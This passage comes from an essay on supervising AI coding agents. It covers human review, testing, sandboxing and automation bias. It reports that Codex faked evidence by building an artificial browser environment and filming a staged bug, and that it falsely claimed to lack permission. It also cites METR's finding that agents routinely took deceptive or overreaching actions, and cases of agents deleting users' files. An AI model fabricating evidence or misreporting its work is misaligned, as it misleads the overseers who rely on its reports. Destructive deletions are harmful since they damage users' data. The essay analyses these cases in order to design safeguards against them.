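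Forgetting doesn't explain this mistake well. A reminder of the limit might have helped, but an experienced researcher who saw that a fifth of the answers were missing would suspect the set-up before announcing a discovery.

Showing the models what Epoch wanted did not always work either. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer drew a clean, simple chart for the same task.

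In November, Hong reported another trial with six models, this time including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for an employee, although two of them lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The organisation is small and its work is unusual, so the result may not apply to a bank or a hospital. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model with a high benchmark score is ready for a job.

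Fable 5.1 can meet the standard on some tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because the model usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. Anson Ho, a senior researcher, had earlier tried to hand over his own work and failed on every task. The practical remedy is therefore to test each kind of task separately and hand it over when the results are good enough. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart but could not design an acceptable graphic, so the word "drunk" fits poorly, because it describes the condition of a whole person and suggests that a model is either fit for work or unfit.

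### A staged bug

An agent can also produce false evidence with some care. In mid-2025, Luu was looking for the change that had introduced a bug in a program's user interface. The usual method is to test a version from the middle of the period, check for the bug, and repeat with the earlier or later half. Ten tests are enough to search about 1,000 changes. The program had no automatic test for the bug, so Luu asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to do the search between two dates.

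Codex first named a change made after the second date, which could not have been the cause. It made one or two other obviously wrong guesses, then named a plausible-looking change. When Luu asked it to prove or disprove this, it replied that it had written a test and confirmed the answer.

Luu then asked for a video of the complete program running in its normal test environment. Codex claimed it didn't have permission to do that, which Luu calls a lie, and offered to record the bug with a browser-automation tool instead. The video was convincing. It showed the feature working before the change and failing after it.

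Luu still felt something was wrong, so he tried both versions by hand. The bug did not appear where the video had shown it. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced a fake failure and filmed that failure.

This is hard to see as a lapse, because a fake of this kind takes several steps that fit together, and the agent had to stay consistent with its conclusion throughout. Codex was coherent, but its goal seems to have been to satisfy the request for proof. One video isn't enough to establish whether it intended to deceive anyone.

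This is a single case involving an old model, but METR found in early 2026 that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to. Overreaching here means knowingly going beyond what the user allowed, for instance by getting around a safeguard. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. The agents' misconduct mostly served the task at hand, as one would expect if training rewards work that looks complete.

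Since then, Luu has used independent checks. Requiring a video or something similar reduces false reports a little, even if nobody examines it closely. Having one agent inspect the video and another inspect the test code behind it reduces them further. In this case, inspecting the test code would have mattered more, because the video looked fine and the fault was in the environment that produced it.

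The comparison would lead a programmer to the wrong remedy. People excuse a drunk colleague's mistakes as carelessness and help with reminders and simpler jobs. An agent that fabricates evidence already has its instructions, and reminding it to prove its claim may prompt the fabrication. A more capable agent could also fabricate more convincing evidence. The programmer needs evidence that the agent can't fake, such as a failure that someone else can reproduce by running the real program.

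### Rules that nobody told the agent

The simplest cause of failure is that nobody told the agent what it needed to know, which is easy to mistake for forgetting. Suppose the shop's accountant wants every refund recorded on the day the goods come back, and mentioned this to the programmer over lunch. The agent records refunds on the day the money leaves the account. Three weeks later the accounts don't balance, and the programmer complains that the agent has lost track again. The session's log doesn't mention the accountant's rule, because the programmer never passed it on.

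This cause probably contributes to some results that look like weakness in the model. Unfamiliar company rules may partly explain why Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded much less often on private companies' code than on Rails. The unstated requirements in Cognition's benchmark are a milder case than the accountant's remark, because a thorough engineer could have found many of them in the surrounding code but could not have found the remark there.

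A model also has less information than a colleague does about what the user wants. It is trained to serve millions of users with different needs, and only the text in its context window shows which user it is working for. A request to "add refunds" could come from thousands of shops, and many of them record a refund on the day they pay it, so the agent's code may be correct for one of those shops.

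The obvious remedy is to supply what is missing, and doing so early can help a lot. The models in Laban and Hayashi's experiment did much better when they had every requirement from the start. The user in that experiment eventually mentioned everything, but an agent that is never told a requirement has no chance to recover, however often it rereads the conversation.

Giving an agent access to the company's documents and messages can help, but the agent still needs some knowledge of the business to tell that there may be something to look for, as with the rule about cents. It can ask the programmer questions before it starts, although Karpathy complained in early 2026 that agents did not ask for clarification when they should.

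The comparison misplaces the fault here, because the instructions left out information the agent needed. A sober genius on the first day of the job would also have recorded the refunds on the wrong date. Repeating the instructions more firmly or buying a larger context window won't supply the missing information. Someone has to write it down, and for a small change that can take longer than writing the code by hand.

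## Must humans supervise, and can they?

Even an agent that never forgets anything has to be told about the accountant's refund date, so weak memory can't be the only reason for human supervision, although the "drunk genius" comparison suggests it is. Supervision includes four jobs: choosing the goal, steering the agent while it works, checking the result, and answering for it if something goes wrong. Different people can do these jobs, and only some have much to do with the agent's memory.

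### Which jobs depend on the agent's memory?

Steering is the part of supervision that depends most on the agent's memory. If an agent loses the rule about cents in the tenth hour, a programmer who is watching can remind it, and an agent with a better memory needs fewer reminders. In *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's customer story about Cognition, Alberti of Cognition says that before Claude Fable 5, agents could stay on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour". Earlier models also got confused when weighing five ideas at once. Cognition now lets Fable 5 work through the night. Anthropic published the story to promote its model, but Karpathy and Willison described a change in the same direction.

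Luu noticed something similar on a smaller scale. When he ran a handful of agents at once, they broke his standing instructions a few times a day. He added a line telling them to reread the instructions after each compaction, and they then broke them only once every week or two. He says the line may have been a placebo, and it no longer seems necessary.

Choosing the goal, or a promising way to reach it, depends much less on memory. Luu wanted a program that could play the board game Azul but knew nothing about how to build one. Every approach that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 suggested was bad. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable failed in the same way when he later repeated the experiment. Fable could carry on alone after 15 to 20 corrections, but the other two could not.

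With about five hours of direction from Luu, the older models built a program that played better than any human. After about 20 hours, it seemed to the Azul world champion to be the stronger player. Luu contributed by deciding which measurements mattered and looking for the causes of bad moves. At one point, for example, the program nearly always opened in column 2. Luu sometimes rearranged the columns partway through a practice game instead of telling the program to play there less often. The program learned what the other columns were worth, and its play improved overall.

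The agents' ideas were bad from the start, so a perfect memory would not have fixed them. Better training might improve their ideas, though good judgment is hard to score automatically. Even a model with excellent judgment could not decide what the shop's owner wants. It could predict that gift cards would raise profits, but the owner might prefer to keep the shop small.

Perfect recall would reduce the need for checking but not eliminate it. An agent that remembered agreeing to use cents would stop storing refunds in dollars, but it could still write faulty logic, miss a requirement that nobody stated, or fake its evidence, as Codex did with Luu's video. A person need not do all the checking, because tests and other agents can do much of it, although models tend to overrate the work of models as capable as themselves.

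A better memory would not let an agent take responsibility for the result, because a model has no money or professional licence to lose. If the shop underpays a thousand refunds, the customers need someone who can pay them back. The person responsible for the code need not have read every line, just as a restaurant owner is responsible for meals that someone else cooked.

But that person does need some control. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. The paper is about AI research, but the definition also suits the shop. An owner who approves code that nobody understands can take the blame for one failure without being able to prevent the next. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on how reviewers turn worries about accountability into decisions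 on particular AI-written changes.

### The case for reading the code

Many engineers think a person should read an agent's code before anyone uses it. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to work because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Reading each other's changes also taught the team how the whole system fitted together. Agents now write code much faster than anyone can read it, so the hard part of engineering has become deciding whether to trust the code. For that reason, Osmani considers review the most valuable skill in software. He has agents sort the incoming changes to his own projects to help him decide where to focus. He also thinks a team with a ten-year-old application needs a different approach from a lone programmer with no users.

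Someone who reads the code can catch problems that the tests don't cover. The programmer who had lunch with the accountant might notice that the refund code uses the wrong date. A reviewer might ask why the shop needs a third function for reading the tax rate. Reviewing code is most worthwhile when a mistake would be hard to undo, as with a change that deletes old orders.

But human reviewers miss serious bugs too. On 13 November 2026, the US aviation authority grounded all departures nationwide for more than four hours, and Microsoft's Outlook was down for most of the day. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) counts major outages at seven organisations within five days. According to Microsoft's initial report, a bug in a July fix made servers lock up under a certain type of load. The faulty code had been running worldwide for more than three months.

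Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. Woodruff believes that people designed, wrote, reviewed and tested all the software and networks that failed, and he worries about what will happen as companies weaken that process. The outages could also be a reason to rely less on review, since a bug that appears only under a certain load is hard to find by reading code. Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, suggests in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* that companies have been using review to solve the wrong problems.

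### A chip company with no routine review

Luu's former employer, the chip designer Centaur, did not review code by default. It had about 20 logic designers and 20 test engineers when he left in 2013, and about 1,000 machines that ran tests at all times. The process worked like this:

1. Before adding a change to the shared design, an engineer ran a short set of tests that took about ten minutes.
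2. About 80% of the machines generated new random tests and ran them.
3. The other 20% reran old tests. The full set took three months to finish.
4. One or two engineers sorted through the failures and fixed the test generator when it raised false alarms.
5. When the team fixed a bug, it kept the test that had found it.

Engineers asked for a review only when they wanted another opinion on something tricky. Luu estimates that typical software companies, which rely on review, ship perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person. That ratio is only his impression, but he has used it to answer people who say shipping without review is too risky.

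Centaur spent roughly 55% of its effort on testing and 45% on development. Half its engineers were testers, and everyone, including the designers who made up the other half, spent about 10% of their time looking for bugs instead of adding features.

The online shop could use the same method. A program would create thousands of random orders, refund some of them, and check rules that should always hold. Every amount should be a whole number of cents, no refund should exceed the payment, and the tax refunded should match the tax charged. The last rule would expose refund code that still used the old 5% rate, if some of the random customers lived in the second state. Nobody would have to read the code to find the bug. But random tests would never reveal the accountant's date, because someone has to know the rule before a program can check it.

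Software engineers often tell Luu that chips are a special case. He replies that he has since tried the method on every kind of software people said it wouldn't work for, and that it worked each time. But Centaur is only one company, and it has specialist testers and human-written designs. Its record is good evidence that a product can be reliable without routine review, but not that a team with weak tests could safely stop reviewing agents' code.

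Agents can't yet run this kind of testing entirely by themselves. Luu has had groups of agents examine a test system, discuss it and improve it over several rounds. This helps, but he has not found a way to keep quality improving without outside feedback. A person can provide that feedback occasionally, or the company can release a change to a few users and watch the logs and support requests. In one of his systems, agents turn each support request into a proposed fix and try to add a test that would have caught the bug. A person still reviews these fixes, and so far none has been for a bug that wasn't real.

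Feedback from users arrives late, though, and only some of them complain. Luu found that a typical major incident affected about 200 users for every support request. Suppose the shop tries its new refund code on 100 customers and it fails for all of them. If each customer has a 1 in 200 chance of complaining, there is a 61% chance that nobody will (0.995¹⁰⁰). A small release limits the harm, but the shop also needs automatic checks on its accounts to detect the failure.

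### Limiting what an agent can do

Reviewing or testing finished code cannot help when an agent deletes something important while working. In July 2026, the technology investor Matt Shumer said that GPT-5.6 had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. A developer, Bruno Lemos, then reported that it had deleted his production database, the one real users depend on. *Directory Change Triggered Failure* describes both cases.

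OpenAI investigated a handful of reports. Willison (2026) quotes the explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex there. On many computers, a setting called HOME holds the location of the user's personal folder. GPT-5.6 tried to point this setting to a temporary folder, then mistakenly deleted the personal folder. This happened most often when Codex had full access to the computer and ran without a sandbox, which keeps an agent away from files it does not need. Sottiaux's explanation fits Shumer's case better than Lemos's, because a production database usually isn't in anyone's personal folder.

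OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare but said they should not happen even without a sandbox, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The company promised extra safeguards and began steering users towards safer settings. Anthropic's Claude Code also deleted most of the files on a user's Mac in December 2025, with a command that listed three project folders and, by accident, the user's home folder. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of the mistake.

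An agent could cause this damage with a single wrong command in the first minute of a session, before it has anything to forget. A person watching the screen would probably not react in time. Someone could approve each command in advance, but after a few hundred harmless ones they might stop reading carefully.

Setting limits beforehand is more dependable. The shop's agent could work on a copy of the code with invented orders, have no password for the real database, and need separate permission to release anything. Then the worst command would destroy only the copy. A spending limit would be sensible too. Luu's friend Dennis Snell left Codex working for a few days on what he expected to be a small task. The first figure it gave him for the cost of the tokens it had used was $60 million, and when he asked again, the figure was $200,000. These limits would not make the refund code correct,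 but they would reduce how much a supervisor has to watch.

### What a person's time adds

Small amounts of human attention can be very valuable. Luu describes agents as terrible at analysing data. In one analysis he saw, Opus 4.8 concluded that a single task was using 514% of the available resources. Yet he lets agents produce analyses he knows will be wrong, corrects the mistakes, and has the agents continue. He estimates that one such analysis would once have taken him two days, or one to three hours with an agent he steered closely. With this method it took about five minutes of his time, spread over several days, though every uncorrected part he looked at was wrong.

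These are one expert's estimates. METR has tried to measure AI's effect on people's work in experiments, most recently in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study from 30 November 2026. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

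That figure measures what a better model adds to a person's work. To measure what the person adds, researchers would have to compare these results with those of agents working alone. The task also had an unusually clear goal, since anyone can time a script. A person might add more on a job like designing the shop's refund policy, where the agent can't easily check its work.

The first of METR's earlier experiments compared work with and without AI, using tools from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. *Waypoint* (2026) recounts that they nevertheless believed the tools had sped them up. The models have changed so much since then that the result is now out of date.

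In February, METR (2026) published an update on a second experiment, which began in August 2025. The 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, later | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
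| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task took.

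Asking people directly also has problems. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers' median estimate was that AI had made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before.

### The time it takes to read

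Reading time limits human supervision when agents produce more code than anyone can read. Suppose a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, though the real rate depends on the code and on how carefully the person reads. At that speed, the browser that embedding-shapes built by directing one agent for three days, at about 20,000 lines, would take about 50 hours to read, or more than six eight-hour days. Carlini's compiler, at 100,000 lines, would take 250 hours. Cursor's 1.6 million lines would take 4,000 hours, which is about two years of full-time work, or one year for a reviewer who read twice as fast.

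Few engineers want to spend their time reviewing code. In earlier research by Houck (*What are code reviews even for?*, 2026), developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review. That is 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week, so one developer would need about 18 weeks to read 20,000 lines.

Review queues are already growing. Houck reports that over a year at Meta, the number of lines in an average change rose by 106% and the number of changes per developer by 51%. If both figures describe the same work, each developer now submits about three times as many lines (2.06 × 1.51). The share of changes that someone reviews within a day is falling, and thousands are waiting in some large groups. Epoch AI found that in OpenAI's public Codex project, there was a small but growing share of days on which one engineer contributed work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided. Those time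 estimates are rough because language models supplied them.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so has an interest in such findings. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) discusses evidence from a neutral source, a paper by two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, with data on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff says the paper supports his argument that agents produce code faster than people can read it, though it also proved another of his claims wrong.

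Many teams have responded by having agents review the code. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI for review did not have less difficulty keeping up. One reason may be that people ignore a reviewer that comments too much. A developer in the study recalled that the first versions of a review bot were "super noisy", so colleagues learned to skip its comments.

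AI reviews can also direct attention to the wrong places. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers read reviews written by a language model. With the reviews, they found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. In the shop, such a review might lead the programmer to fix ten badly chosen names in the refund code and still miss the wrong tax rate.

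### Trusting the agent too much

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, such as a suggestion to convert the shop's cents to dollars. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, if an AI reviewer doesn't mention the refund date, the programmer may assume the date is right.

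People can badly misjudge how well they are doing. *Waypoint* cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote code with more security holes than those without one, but rated their code as more secure. It also cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. This is a particular problem with coding agents because they usually describe their work in fluent, confident summaries.

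Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. The summary "refunds use the correct tax rate" gives the programmer nothing to check, whereas a sample order of $100, with 8% tax and a refund of $108, takes seconds to verify. Asking people to decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. The programmer could work out the right refund for a few orders before looking at what the agent's code produces.

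Such checking takes time. In one study that *Waypoint* cites, programmers spent 22.4% of their sessions verifying the AI's suggestions. A reviewer with thousands of changes waiting may be tempted to skip it. In the *Level Up!* study, 46% of the developers surveyed were often worried that reliance on AI was making reviews shallower. That figure doesn't measure how many bugs they miss, and the experiments on security and explanations mostly tested older tools. But nothing in them suggests that better models will make people more careful, and supervisors who see fewer mistakes have less reason to look closely.

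### Losing skill and losing touch

A supervisor also has to know enough to recognise a mistake. Programmers have traditionally gained that knowledge by writing code, which agents now do for them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews controlled experiments on learning, in which people repeatedly performed better while they had AI's help but no better, or worse, when they later worked without it. The results vary widely with how people use the AI. The paper warns that this does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale, because the experiments are small and the records of everyday AI use do not show what people can do alone.

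*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses a larger set of records, covering 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose activity showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. The study found no such link among users who had qualified for elite contests such as the ICPC. Among newer contestants who reached the ICPC, those whose habits had shifted further towards these signs tended to do better in contests that ban AI.

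Elite contestants may use AI to practise more, while others use it to avoid practising. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use AI, so struggling programmers may have turned to it more often. If the first explanation is right, using AI does not necessarily make someone a worse supervisor. A programmer who asks an agent to explain the refund code, predicts what the code will do and tests the prediction could learn a lot.

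Experienced engineers may instead lose skills they once had. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to handle the rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine work that keeps them in practice. Her evidence came from industrial plants, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that it applies to code review only by analogy. Reviewers may keep some of their skill by reading code every day, unlike a plant operator who mostly watches dials.

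Agents also let people take on work they have never been able to do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond their reach. This is a benefit, but people are also least able to spot an agent's mistakes in such work. Choudhuri argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to supply the judgment. For example, a designer who has never handled payments can now add them to the shop in an afternoon without knowing what a good payment test looks like.

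Even a highly skilled engineer can lose familiarity with a particular system. Chan and colleagues warn that people who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge of a codebase that they need to find errors, though they present this as a possibility, not a measured effect. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that the main bottleneck in software has moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. The survey's sponsor, Undo, sells debugging tools, but the finding is consistent with Osmani's point that teams used to learn their systems by reading each other's changes.

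The supervisor forgets things too. People can actively hold only about four ideas in mind at once, and many programmers now divide their attention among several agents. Fabian Giesen, a programmer whom Luu quotes, says that when he has to wait minutes or hours for the result of an experiment, he does other work, and the experiment "literally drops out of my short-term memory" unless he keeps notes. He also makes more mistakes because his attention is so divided. He was talking about traditional programming, but a person who supervises five agents does much the same waiting and switching between tasks.

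By the tenth hour, the programmer who agreed on the rule about cents may therefore be no more likely to remember it than the agent. An automatic test that rejects decimal prices would catch the mistake whichever of them made it. But the programmer would still have to realise that the rule was worth testing, preferably in the first hour, while they remembered why it mattered.
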